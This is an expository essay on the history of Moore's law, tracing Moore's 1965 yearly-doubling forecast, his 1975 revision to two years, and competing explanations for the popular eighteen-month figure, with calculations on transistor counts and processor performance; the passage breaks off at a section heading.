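# Moore's 1975 revision to two-year doubling and the eighteen-month version of Moore's law

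## The 1965 forecast and how it came to be called Moore's law

Moore's law is the popular name for a forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will double at a regular interval. People give the interval as twelve, eighteen or twenty-four months. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, gave twelve months in a 1965 magazine article and about twenty-four in a 1975 conference talk. The eighteen-month figure is perhaps the most quoted, but Moore never gave it, and it was other people who spread it.

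A chip, or integrated circuit, is an electronic circuit built in one piece on silicon. A component is a single transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor in that circuit. Moore called the number of components on one chip its "complexity". Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it into pieces that each carry one chip. Each piece is called a die, and the yield is the share of dice that work.

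A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Over ten years, it grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, if it doubles every year, and by a factor of 2^5, or 32, if it doubles every two years. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of G in t years has a doubling time of t divided by the base-two logarithm of G.

### The cost curve

In 1965 Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a young California chip company. For its 35th anniversary issue, the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to predict the industry's next ten years. At the time, integrated circuits had few buyers outside the military. They cost more than the same circuits wired from separate parts, and many engineers preferred to buy transistors and do the wiring themselves. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the article's main message was that integrated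 circuits would make electronics cheap. He used the growth rate that made the article famous to support that point.

Forecasts at the time varied widely. Moore remembered a 1964 panel in New York at which one executive expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year, another expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and a third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the industry would need 3,000 wafers a year and spend $30,000 making them.

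Moore (1965), in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, started from a chip's cost per component. The silicon and package for a simple chip cost about the same whether they hold five components or ten, so doubling the count nearly halves the cost of each. But a bigger circuit has more places for a flaw, and one flaw can ruin the whole chip. Past a certain number of components, the yield drops so fast that the cost per component rises again. Cost per component plotted against the number of components is therefore a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the most economical number of components for that year's technology.

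A toy model (not Moore's) shows why the bottom of the U-shaped cost curve moves. Let C be the cost of making and packaging one die, N the number of components on it and Y the yield. Each component on a working chip then costs C/(N × Y). Suppose the yield falls exponentially with N, as e^(−N/M), where M is larger for finer and cleaner manufacturing processes. The cost per component is then lowest at N = M, where it equals e × C/M. If engineers double M by shrinking the components or removing defects, and C stays the same, the curve shifts down and to the right, so that the most economical chip holds twice as many components and each costs half as much.

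Moore's estimates move in the same direction, though less neatly. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) put the bottom of the curve at about ten components in 1962. In the 1965 article, he put it at 50 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make. A chip with twenty times the components at a tenth of the cost each would cost twice as much, so "cheapest" here refers to the component rather than the chip.

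Sceptics doubted that large chips would work at all. Moore recalled in 2006 that individual transistors had yields of 10 to 20 percent, and that critics concluded a chip with eight of them would have a yield of 0.2 to the eighth power, or about one good chip in 390,000. This calculation wrongly assumed that transistors fail independently. Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) that a defect takes up space, so two transistors side by side tend to fail from the same flaw. An eight-transistor chip turned out to have roughly the same yield as a single transistor.

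### From one transistor to 65,000 components

The ten-year forecast came from a second graph. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore had drawn this five-point graph for an internal Fairchild paper. He plotted the number of components against the year on a scale where each step up is a doubling, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. The first point, counted as one component, was the planar transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959, a flat design on which practical integrated circuits depended. The next points were Fairchild's early circuits, including one with four transistors and six resistors. The last point was a device still in the laboratory, with 50 to 60 components.

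The points lay close to a line representing a doubling every year, and Moore extended that line for another decade. He wrote that the complexity that minimised cost had grown "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year". He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason why the rate should not hold for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components on a chip in 1975.

Five data points, one of them a single transistor, were thin support for a thousandfold extrapolation, but Moore also checked whether a chip with 65,000 components would fit on a wafer. Fairchild's tolerances already allowed transistors to sit two thousandths of an inch apart, which gives 500 to the inch and 250,000 to the square inch. At that density, 65,000 components need only about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were already an inch or more across. The industry would have to raise its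 yields, which Moore thought would take engineering effort rather than new research, but it would not have to print finer features than it already could.

The article's numbers do not quite agree. Tom Halfhill checked them in Microprocessor Report (2004). Starting from 50 components in 1965, yearly doubling gives 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975. Moore's figure of 1,000 for 1970 is 38 percent too low, and his 65,000 for 1975 is 27 percent too high.

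The most likely explanation is that the two figures come from different graphs. Moore took the 1,000 from the cost curves. The lowest point of the U-shaped curve moves from about ten components in 1962 to 50 in 1965 and 1,000 in 1970, which gives doubling times of roughly fifteen and then fourteen months, approximate because the inputs are round numbers. The 65,000 appears to be the end of the straight line on the second graph. One component in 1959, doubled every year until 1975, becomes 2^16, or 65,536, and the same line passes through 64 in 1965 rather than 50. If that is right, the exact twelve-month rate comes from the second graph, and the cost curves alone would have suggested slightly slower doubling.

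More importantly, later versions of the law left out what Moore was counting. He counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, not the components on an average chip or the most that anyone could fit on one. Halfhill complains that the popular version, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every twelve months, leaves out cost. That version also counts only transistors instead of all components. The difference mattered in the 1960s because, as Mack notes, many integrated circuits then had more resistors than transistors.

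Moore explained in 1995 why he had treated the cheapest point and the largest chip as nearly the same thing. He said the cost rises so steeply beyond the bottom of the U that the most complex chip on the market could not be much more complex than the most economical one. That seems fair for 1965, but it is harder to accept for the chips that people later used to illustrate the law. One of Halfhill's examples from 2004, a version of Intel's Itanium 2 processor with 592 million transistors, sold for $4,226.

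By Moore's own reckoning, the forecast was very good. In an interview that Intel published for the fortieth anniversary, quoted in the Computer History Museum's *The 40th Anniversary of Moore's Law with Gordon Moore and Carver Mead* (2005), he said that instead of ten doublings "we got nine over the 10 years". His 1975 data support that count. The largest chip in them, an Intel memory chip, had about 32,000 components, half of what he had forecast, and nine doublings from 64 give 32,768. Nine doublings in ten years is one every thirteen months or slightly more. The comparison is slightly loose because Moore chose that chip as the most complex device available, while the forecast had been about the most economical one.

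### Who named it, and when

The word "law" does not appear in the 1965 article, and the graph seems to have circulated for some years without a name. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who consulted weekly for Fairchild, told Courtland in *Q&A* that Moore gave him copies of the plot long before it appeared in print. Soon after Ted Hoff joined Intel in 1968, Moore called him in to look at the chart. In *Notes on Moore's Law*, Hoff (2016) describes it as "what we now call Moore's Law", which suggests that nobody called it that then.

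Mead usually gets the credit for the name, including from Halfhill and the Computer History Museum. Moore was less specific in *The Law That's Not a Law*. He told Courtland (2015) that the forecast proved "amazingly correct" and that a colleague who saw this "dubbed this Moore's Law". Moore could not bring himself to say the phrase for a long time, and took about twenty years to get used to it.

Mead is not certain whether he or a journalist named Waller coined the term. *The Murky Origins of "Moore's Law"* reports what he told a writer for *IEEE Spectrum*, who telephoned him for the fiftieth anniversary to track down its first use. The phrase had come up while he and Waller were talking, he said in a passage that Caltech's *Media* page reproduces, "and then it came out in the article and it stuck". Waller may be the Larry Waller who co-wrote a 1981 article on Mead's methods of chip design,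 which the same page lists. If Mead remembers correctly, the name entered public use through a particular printed article, which a patient search of old trade magazines should turn up.

In 2005, on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Barry Popik asked when the term was coined, under the heading *Moore's Law (1965, 1972?)*, and apparently got no answer. Goncharoff (2015) raised the question again on the same list in *Moore's Law*. The earliest citation in the *Oxford English Dictionary* was then a 1977 article in *Science*, *Large-scale integration*, by Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore. Goncharoff had also found a declassified 1976 paper, co-written by Mead for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The paper refers to Moore and his work several times but never uses the term. This is weak evidence against an early coinage, because the phrase would have fit naturally there,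 but people often keep nicknames out of formal writing.

Recollections date the coinage to between about 1970 and about 1975, earlier than the printed evidence does. The Sun Journal reported in a fortieth-anniversary story that Mead coined the term in the early 1970s. A 2015 item on Caltech's page says he did so around 1975, after Moore had changed the forecast. Moore also placed the naming after both the 1965 article and the 1975 talk, but he was writing three decades later and gave no year.

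The date of the name matters because Moore announced the slower rate in December 1975. Anyone who spoke of Moore's law before then meant yearly doubling, because no other version existed. If the Sun Journal's date is right, the name first referred to yearly doubling and was later applied to the two-year rate. If the phrase was coined later, in 1976 for example, it could have meant either rate, or neither in particular, because Moore's revision left yearly doubling in place for about another five years. Moore said in 2006 that the term named "a type of prediction".

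The best contemporary clue is in the text of the 1975 talk, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. Moore (1975) compared the actual growth of chips since 1959 with the 65,000-fold increase that "the annual doubling law" required. He didn't attach his name to the law, but he was already using the word "law" for the twelve-month rate, which he gave up in the same talk.

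## How the 1975 talk arrived at two years

*Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* is three printed pages long and gives the two-year rate in one sentence near the end. Moore split sixteen years of growth into three causes, asked how long each could last, and concluded that one had nearly run out. He based the rate on this analysis rather than on a curve fitted to recent chips.

### Three sources of growth

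The sixteen years run from the planar transistor of 1959 to a 1975 charge-coupled device (CCD) memory chip that held 16,384 bits. The chip stored bits as packets of charge and moved them along a row of devices. Moore set out to explain the full 65,000-fold growth that yearly doubling required, although the chip, with two components per bit, had only about half of the 65,000 components this implied.

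Part of the growth came from larger chips. The area of the largest ones had grown about 20-fold as manufacturers reduced defects. Moore later gave much of the credit to a change in printing, from pressing the pattern against the wafer to projecting it optically.

Finer lines also let more components fit in the same area. The first integrated circuits, in 1961, had lines about 25 micrometres wide, and the 1975 chip had lines of 5 micrometres. Components shrink in both directions, so lines one-fifth as wide allow 25 times as many components in the same area. The gaps between lines take up space too, so Moore used the average of line width and spacing. He left out the 1959 transistor, which was deliberately made large, and fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the rest. Over the full sixteen years, the fit gives about a 32-fold increase in density.

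Larger dice and finer lines together account for a factor of 20 × 32, or 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less space. On early chips, wiring and the barriers that isolate components took up much of the surface. Engineers found more compact ways to isolate components, and a newer kind of transistor, the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) type, could be packed more tightly. Moore pointed out that cleverness had contributed more than either of the other factors.

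Moore never measured cleverness directly. It is whatever remains after dividing the total by the other two factors, so an error in any of those numbers changes it. With the 32,000 components that the chip actually had, the remainder is about 50 instead of 100, which is still the largest of the three factors.

The table restates Moore's factors as doublings, which add up where the factors multiply.

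| Source of growth | Factor, 1959 to 1975 | Doublings | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dice | about 20 | 4.3 | no change in trend |
| Finer lines | about 32 | 5.0 | no change in the near future |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 | at most another factor of four |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16.0 | slower growth by about 1980 |

### Why cleverness was running out

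Moore saw no obstacle to larger dice. Extending the trend to 1980 gave a die 0.3 inches square, which would fit easily on the three-inch wafers then in use. Defects had no fundamental cause, so he expected manufacturers to keep removing them for as long as it paid. He said wafers had grown about as fast as dice and would probably keep growing. A colleague at Intel later worked out that this trend implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000, and Moore retold the story in 2006 to show how ridiculous extrapolating exponentials can be.

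Lines could also become much finer. Single transistors with features smaller than a micrometre already worked, so Moore expected no basic problem until lines and spaces had shrunk from 5 micrometres to 1 or less. That reduction would bring at least as much improvement as the previous fifteen years had. Experiments with electron beams and X-rays suggested that manufacturers would be able to print such patterns.

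Unlike the other two factors, cleverness has a limit, because once components cover the whole surface, a better layout cannot fit in any more. The CCD memory was already close to that limit. Its storage array needed no electrical contacts to individual components, and its electrodes sat as close together as the printing process allowed. Moore thought better packing could add at most another factor of four, and only in memories that read their bits out one after another, as CCDs do.

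### From twenty months to two years

Moore's figures imply a more exact rate than the two years he announced. Without the gains he attributed to cleverness, the sixteen years would have brought 9.3 doublings, one every 20.6 months, instead of 16. This calculation uses only die area and line width, so the result is the same whether total growth was 65,000-fold or half that.

Moore wrote that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years". He reached two years by rounding, as he explained in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*. He had said in 1975 that larger dice and finer lines accounted for about half of the progress. A closer look at his graph gave "more like 60 percent", but he didn't think the data were good enough for such precision, "so I stuck with half". Halving the earlier rate of one doubling a year gave one every two years.

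Moore's 60 percent was a share of the progress, not a yearly growth rate. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) converts the three factors into yearly growth of 20 percent from larger dice, 25 percent from finer lines and 33 percent from cleverness. The first two combine to give 50 percent a year, which doubles in 20.5 months and agrees with the calculation above. But the article then replaces the 50 percent with Moore's 60 percent and arrives at a doubling about every eighteen months. Sixty percent of a doubling each year is a factor of 2^0.6, or growth of about 52 percent, which doubles in 20 months.

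In the 1975 paper, Moore expected the new slope by "the end of the decade", not immediately. His allowance of a factor of four for cleverness happens to fit that date very well. Doubling every year from 1975 to 1980 would take five doublings. Larger dice and finer lines, at their old pace, would supply 2.9 of them, leaving 2.1 for cleverness, or a factor of about 4.3.

The paper doesn't spell out this sum, and Moore later gave a different reason for the delay, writing in 2006, "I knew too much." Intel had a 64K CCD memory almost ready to announce and was working on a 256K version (K here means 1,024 bits). At two components per bit, these would have about 131,000 and 524,000 components. Yearly doubling from the 1975 chip reaches the first figure in 1977 and the second in 1979, so two products Moore already knew about would have kept the industry doubling yearly for most of the five years.

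He also predicted chips with "several million components" within ten years. If the count doubled every year from 32,768 components in 1975, it would reach about 1 million in 1980. Doubling every two years from then on would bring it to 5.9 million in 1985.

### Microprocessors were not the reason

People often explain the revision differently. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore added newer data with "a higher mix of microprocessor designs that were somewhat less dense than memories" and slowed his forecast. Laws (2015), also writing for the museum, says in *Moore's Law@50* that Moore modified the trend after adding microprocessors and memories to his original handful of simple chips. Both accounts suggest that the new data flattened the curve.

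The paper does not support this. Moore opens by saying that complexity had "approximately doubled every year" since integrated circuits began, and he mentions microprocessors only in passing, as something this progress had made affordable. His argument for slower growth depends on the CCD memory, the densest chip he had. If anything, chips less dense than memories would have been a reason to expect fast growth to last longer, because their designers still had wasted space to remove.

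Moore gave the same explanation thirty years later, in a public conversation with Carver Mead that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed. He said he had changed the rate because "we had squeezed all the waste space out". The active areas in CCD memories already lay against one another, so he expected that source of growth to end and only the other two to continue.

There is a better case that growth had already begun to slow, though Moore did not argue from it. The 1975 chip had half the components he had forecast in 1965. Semiconductor Digest dates the slowdown to this chip and notes that the 64K DRAM, the next step in standard computer memory, went on sale in 1979, three years later than yearly doubling required. In December 1975, however, a shortfall of one doubling in sixteen looked like ordinary scatter, and nobody could know how late the 64K DRAM would be.

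The way Moore chose his data is another reason to doubt the microprocessor story. His graph shows the upper edge of what was on the market, so adding simpler chips would not have lowered it. Moore (1979), in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?*, a talk at Caltech about very large chips, says that the points are a "sprinkling of the most complex circuit types" and that most circuits fall well below the curve. Of the products that Intel had introduced in the previous two years, few came near what he called the "Moore's Law" limit. (The phrase, which he put in quotation marks, is an early exception to his long avoidance of it.)

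The graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained that it was hard to find any product from those years that came close to the limit. Manufacturers could make larger circuits but didn't know which ones to make. Large circuits needed more connections than the available packages could provide, and each tended to suit only one customer's machine. Moore remembered discussions about how to design and make several hundred new types of chip every week, in batches of perhaps 10 to 100. Calculators and memory chips gave manufacturers large circuits worth making, because they sold in large numbers and needed few connections.

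The gap weakens the claim that complexity doubled every year without interruption. For about three years the best chips on sale fell short of the line, and Moore left them out because he wanted to show what the technology could do. A graph of the largest chip sold in each year would have dipped in the late 1960s and then recovered steeply. The gap doesn't affect his two-year forecast much, because he based the forecast on die area and line width.

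### What happened after 1975

The CCD memories on which Moore had based his five-year delay never reached the market. Memory chips had begun to lose bits at random, and engineers could not reproduce the errors. They traced the errors to small amounts of radioactive material in the chips' packaging, which gave off alpha particles. An alpha particle passing through the silicon frees enough charge to erase a stored bit. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan also records these "soft errors" in the 64K generation of DRAM.

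DRAM survived the problem, but CCD memory did not. CCDs are especially sensitive to this kind of radiation for the same reason that they work well as image sensors in cameras. Intel found its CCDs very useful for studying the errors and testing remedies, but introduced no more of them as memories.

Without these chips, the slope changed almost immediately. In January 1979 Moore still expected the change "at about the present time". By 1995 he could plot twenty years of data, which showed that growth had slowed starting with the 1975 chip. His reasoning about the rate had been sound, but his forecast was too high because it included five extra years of yearly doubling.

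The largest chips of 1985 show by how much. A DRAM also has two components per bit, a transistor and a capacitor, plus some supporting circuitry. In September 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Begins Production of 'Megachip'* described the 256K chip as the most advanced in regular production. AT&T had just started making one-megabit chips for customers to try, and several Japanese companies had reached about the same stage. By early 1986, Toshiba was reportedly shipping 100,000 one-megabit chips a month, according to the newspaper report *Japanese firms test four-megabit chips*.

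| Largest chip in 1985 | Components |
|---|---|
| Moore's forecast, slowing after 1980 | 5.9 million |
| Doubling every 20.6 months from 1975 | 1.9 million |
| Doubling every two years from 1975 | 1.0 million |
| 256K DRAM, in regular production | 0.5 million |
| One-megabit DRAM, samples and limited production | 2.1 million |

The first three rows are calculated from 32,768 components in 1975. The forecast is about eleven times the count for the chip in regular production and nearly three times the count for the chip customers were just starting to receive. Both slower curves fall between the counts for the two real chips. Processors were further below the forecast. Intel's 386, launched that October, had 275,000 transistors.

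### Twenty-one months and twenty-six months

Memory chips arrived in fourfold steps, so a single year's data can't show whether 20.6 months or two years was the better rate, but the difference is clearer over two decades. In 1995 Moore compared the record with both rates and found it very close to the projection based on die area and line width alone. He said that if he had trusted his data and drawn that line in 1975, he would have had "much more reason to be proud".

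His example was the 64-megabit DRAM, which he expected to go on sale that year. It has 4,096 times the capacity of the 1975 chip, which is twelve doublings in twenty years, or one every 20 months. Moore remarked that the chip would fit his plot better if it slipped to 1996, which would make the doubling time exactly 21 months. When he was asked in 2005 how fast complexity had grown since his revised forecast, he again gave that number. According to Microprocessor Report, he told the audience that it had been "closer to every 21 months" and that the pace had lately increased. He thought this was because companies now knew the curve and believed they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it.

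A curve fitted to 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s gives a doubling about every 26 months, longer than Moore's 21 months. The curve tracks transistors per square millimetre, while Moore's figure refers to the whole chip. Density leaves out the growth of the die, one of the two factors Moore expected to continue, so it should double more slowly than the count per chip.

The yearly rate usually given with this fit is 31 percent. The 26-month doubling time comes from treating that as a continuous rate, with growth compounding at every moment instead of once a year. The doubling time is then the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.31, which is 2.24 years, or just under 27 months. If a quantity were 31 percent larger each year, it would take almost 31 months to double. Doubling every 26 months means growth of about 38 percent from one year to the next.

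The number of bits per DRAM chip grew faster than either rate. The Computer History Museum gives a fourfold increase about every three years, or a doubling every eighteen months, with 4K chips in 1973, 16K in 1976 and 64K in 1979. If density doubled every 26 months over the same period, the rest of the increase had to come from larger dies, whose area would need to grow about fourfold in ten years. That is somewhat slower than the die growth Moore had measured up to 1975, which is consistent with his 1995 remark that the trend had become slightly less steep.

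DRAM doubled in less than the 21 months that Moore reported, partly because it started from a smaller size. Moore's starting point was a CCD memory with 16K bits in 1975, and DRAM reached that size a year later. He mentioned the faster pace in an interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*: "For a while we were doubling every 18 months." In the same answer, he gave two years as his forecast and said that the industry was by then "pretty near that".

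## Where the eighteen-month figure came from

The best account of the figure's origin comes from David House, who worked at Intel for 22 years and managed the team behind its "Intel Inside" advertising. He traced the figure to the way Intel sold processors, not to memory chips. He gave this explanation in front of Moore in 2005, while hosting the conversation between Moore and Carver Mead that Microprocessor Report transcribed.

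Someone in the audience had asked Mead why people keep misquoting Moore's law. Mead talked about belief in the future, and House then offered a more practical reason. He said that a doubling of transistors every two years "wasn't very useful in selling microprocessors", but that this growth allowed performance to double about every 18 months, so Intel promoted the performance figure instead. People then said that transistors doubled every 18 months. Moore agreed and jokingly credited House with changing the law to 18 months. House replied that he had always quoted the figure as a corollary to Moore's law.

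House's account is good evidence about Intel's marketing, because he took part in it and Moore confirmed what he said. It is weaker evidence about how everyone else came to confuse performance with transistor counts. House was recalling events many years later, and he named no advertisement, speech or article that a historian could check.

### Moore's denials

By then, Moore had been denying for years that the figure was his. "I never said 18 months," he told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), without suggesting who had. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* quotes a similar denial from 2000, when Moore explained that an Intel colleague had combined the two-year rate with the rise in clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes each second.

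By 2003 Moore was naming the colleague as House. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) told a conference of chip designers that House had restated the law in terms of processor performance and decided that performance grew a little faster than the number of components. *Moore on Moore*, an essay on the law's history, quotes at length a 2005 interview for Intel in which Moore repeated this explanation and added that the eighteen-month figure had even got onto Intel's website. Tuomi found the figure there in April 2002, applied to transistors and credited to Moore's 1965 article.

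Moore sounded more certain about House's role on some occasions than on others, so House's own statement matters more. In the 2003 talk Moore called House "the guy who said 18 months, not me". But he told Intel's interviewer "I think it was Dave House", and in an undated interview with Engineer Live he said the figure "probably" came from House.

In his 2003 talk, Moore said that House's figure was about processor performance. eWeek reported instead that House had claimed the number of transistors would double in 18 months, the same mistake that House later described. The article also dated Moore's revision to 1985 instead of 1975.

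### The date

Wikipedia's article on Moore's law dates House's remark to 1975, which is hard to believe. That year Moore still forecast yearly doubling until about 1980, so anyone who combined that rate with faster transistors would have gotten a doubling time of less than twelve months, not eighteen.

Intel also had little reason to advertise processor performance so early. Moore recalled at the 2005 event that for most of the 1970s Intel did much more business in development systems, the special computers its customers used to design products, than in processors. According to Tuomi, processors brought in only a small part of Intel's revenue until the 80286 of 1982. Moore didn't date House's remark in his 2003 talk, but he mentioned it directly after his own two forecasts, which may be why people dated it to 1975.

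House gave a better clue when he said the 18-month figure was especially useful "during the RISC and CISC wars", a contest between two ways of designing a processor. A processor's instruction set is the list of basic operations it can perform. A complex instruction set computer (CISC) has many instructions, some of which carry out several steps at once. A reduced instruction set computer (RISC) has fewer, simpler instructions that the hardware can run very quickly. Intel's processors were CISC designs. In the mid-1980s, companies such as Sun and MIPS brought out RISC rivals, which they promoted for their speed.

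The contest was most intense from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. In 1988 a group of workstation makers set up SPEC to write standard performance tests, and it published the first set in 1989. Tuomi says companies have used results from such tests mainly for marketing. The contest faded in the mid-1990s, after Intel began to build processors that broke complex instructions into simpler internal ones. House may have quoted his figure before the late 1980s, but his account fits that period much better than 1975.

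Tuomi's chronology is harder to reconcile with House's. He writes that people described Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months in the 1980s, and as a doubling of processor power only from about 1990. If so, the supposed misquotation came before the claim it misquoted. But the earliest example in the body of his article is Robert Cringely's 1992 book *Accidental Empires*, which is too late to settle the order. A few dated advertisements or articles from the 1980s would be better evidence than any further recollection.

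### Other explanations

If the transistor version came first, memory chips are its obvious source. DRAM capacity doubled about every 18 months, and a memory chip's capacity is a fair guide to its transistor count. The 18-month figure was therefore roughly correct for transistors on DRAM chips, and people could have arrived at it without misquoting House.

People certainly carried the memory formula over to processors. In *More on Moore's Law*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Brenner (2001) pointed out a contradiction in an article the magazine had published the year before. The article's graph showed the number of transistors on Intel processors doubling about every 26 months, but the caption described the growth as "a factor of four every three years", or a doubling every 18 months. The 18-month figure probably arose independently in DRAM and in Intel's marketing, with each version making the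 other sound familiar, although no one involved has said so.

Halfhill gave a simpler explanation in Microprocessor Report in 2004, the year before House spoke. He wrote that chips began to progress faster again a few years after Moore's revision, but Moore didn't seem interested in changing his law a second time, so other people split the difference between 12 and 24 months and settled on 18. In his book *The Road Ahead* (1995), Bill Gates had already described 18 months as the average of Moore's two forecasts.

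Neither Halfhill nor Gates identified anyone who had done the averaging, and since 18 is halfway between 12 and 24, the explanation would have been easy to make up afterwards. Averaging doubling times also gives the wrong rate. Ten years of yearly doubling followed by ten years of two-year doubling would produce 15 doublings in 20 years, or one every 16 months. Gates's average happened to be right for 1995, the year he published it. Moore's forecasts imply ten doublings from 1965 to 1975 and another ten, at the slower rate, from 1975 to 1995, for a total of 20 doublings in 30 years, or one every 18 months.

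House's explanation spread slowly. Even in the mid-2000s, people who had written about the law could not say where the eighteen-month figure came from when a historian asked them.

### Transistor count times speed

House's corollary rests on a short calculation. A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of 2^(24/18), or 2.52, in 24 months, while the number of transistors doubles. If performance is proportional to both the number of transistors and their speed, then speed must rise by the remaining factor of 1.26 every two years, which doubles it in six years.

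There was a good physical reason to expect faster transistors. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its operating voltage by the same proportion. Suppose they reduce everything to 0.7 of its former size:

- Each transistor takes up half the area (0.7 × 0.7), so twice as many fit on the same chip.
- Each transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip can run 1.41 times as fast.
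- Each transistor uses half the power, even at the higher speed, so a chip with twice as many runs no hotter.

This is called Dennard scaling. If manufacturers shrink transistors in this way every two years, performance grows by a factor of 2 × 1.41, or 2.83, in that time. It then doubles every 16 months, which is faster than House's figure of 18 months.

But manufacturers were slower than that for most of the period. Moore said in his 2003 talk that each reduction to 0.7 had historically taken about three years, and that the interval had only recently fallen to two. Two three-year steps halve the dimensions and so double the speed in six years. House's 18-month figure requires exactly this growth in speed. The number of transistors could still double every two years because chips also grew larger. Nobody has said that House used Dennard's theory, so the exact match may be luck, but his figure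 was a reasonable estimate for the 1980s.

Tuomi argues that this calculation cannot be the source of the figure because people already quoted 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising only slowly. His own data do not support the objection. They show that the average clock speed of desktop computers sold in the United States grew about fourfold in the first decade, doubling every five years. If transistors also doubled every two years, performance would double every 17 months. Between 1986 and 1995 clock speeds grew almost tenfold, and the same calculation gives about 14 months.

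A more serious problem is the assumption that twice as many transistors do twice as much work. Designers usually use the extra transistors to make a processor run one program faster, for instance by storing data nearby or starting several instructions at once. Each addition helps less than the one before. Fred Pollack, an engineer at Intel, estimated that a single processor's performance rises only with the square root of its transistor count. Under Pollack's rule, doubling the transistors makes a processor about 1.41 times as fast at the same clock speed.

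A rough check supports him. The Intel 8088, the processor in the original IBM PC, needed an average of twelve clock cycles per instruction, according to Tuomi, while processors in 2002 could complete three or more instructions per cycle, an improvement of at least 36 times. Over the same period, Intel went from 29,000 transistors in the 8088 to 42 million in the Pentium 4, a factor of about 1,450, whose square root is 38. The closeness of the match is partly coincidence, because the first figure compares an average with a maximum and because much of the Pentium 4 was memory.

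The result therefore depends heavily on which assumptions go into it. The table assumes that transistor counts double every two years.

| How performance depends on transistor count | Transistors shrink every three years | Transistors shrink every two years |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the count | 18 months | 16 months |
| With the square root of the count (Pollack's rule) | 29 months | 24 months |

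Under Pollack's rule, even ideal Dennard scaling every two years makes performance grow only as fast as the transistor count. For performance to double in close to 18 months, clock speeds had to rise faster than Dennard scaling alone would allow. They did so from 1986 to 1995, partly because designers divided each instruction into shorter steps. Combining Pollack's rule with the clock speeds that Tuomi reports for those years gives a performance doubling time of about 20 months.

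### What measurements show

Measured performance came close to that. In a 2003 talk, Moore plotted Intel's processors from 1971 onwards and found growth of about 50 percent a year, or a doubling about every 20 months. He called House's figure "pretty close". John Hennessy and David Patterson, whose textbook *Computer Architecture* tracks processors on standard test programs, give 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, which is also a doubling about every 20 months. Doubling every 18 months would have required 59 percent. Over ten years, 52 percent annual growth gives a 66-fold improvement, while doubling every 18 months gives about a 100-fold improvement.

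Older measurements show much slower growth. Until the mid-1990s Intel rated its processors in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Tuomi found that these ratings rose about tenfold in the first ten years, doubling every three years, and grew at about the same rate in the next ten. After the 80286 they did not rise for about three and a half years. Another curve fitted to MIPS ratings shows growth of around 30 percent a year, which means they doubled every 28 to 32 months, depending on how the growth compounds.

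Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of chips. Intel sold at least ten versions of the 386, some designed for low cost or low power, and a trend fitted to all of them will be flatter than one fitted to the fastest. MIPS ratings also don't account for how much work each instruction does. Intel's first processor handled four bits of data at a time and the 386 handled 32, but an instruction on either counts the same. Scores on the standard test programs also depend on the compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, so some of the measured improvement in processors was really an improvement in compilers. SPEC revised its tests in 1992 partly because manufacturers had learned to write compilers specifically to score well on them.

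The 486 shows why House wanted to talk about performance. Intel's first version, in 1989, ran at 20 MIPS. A version from 1990 reached 27, and one from 1991 reached 41. Performance doubled in two years without an increase in the number of transistors.

The 18-month claim was therefore a large exaggeration before the mid-1980s and a slight one from then until about 2003. It then stopped being even roughly true because Dennard scaling, which requires voltage to fall along with transistor dimensions, broke down. Moore said in 2003 that supply voltages had fallen from 12 volts to 5 and then to about 3 and below, and that he suspected a limit near one volt. He was more worried about leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is switched off. Leakage power was growing exponentially, and total power was also a problem, since he did not want a laptop to use a kilowatt.

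At the 2005 event, Moore recalled that one of Intel's engineers had plotted the power density of its processors. The line passed the level of a nuclear reactor and would have reached that of the sun's surface a few years later. Intel gave up on ever higher clock speeds and began putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. *Moore on Moore* dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006 and notes that performance has grown more slowly since then, although transistor counts have kept rising.

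Without faster clocks, a two-year doubling of transistors can at best double performance every two years, and only for work that programmers can divide among the cores. For a single core, Pollack's rule gives a doubling every four years. In Hennessy and Patterson's figures, performance growth fell to 23 percent a year between 2003 and 2011, a doubling every 40 months. It then slowed to 12 percent a year or less until 2015, and to about 3.5 percent over the next few years. At that last rate, performance takes 20 years to double.

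## What happens to forecasts when the versions are confused

People who use Moore's law in a forecast can get the doubling period, the quantity or the author wrong. The period may be 12, 18 or 24 months. The quantity may be the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, the largest number of transistors on any chip, the number of transistors per square millimetre, the speed of a processor, or the amount of computing a dollar buys. Crediting Moore with the eighteen-month figure doesn't change the calculation, but it gives an estimate from Intel's marketing the authority of his own forecast.

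### How the confusions spread

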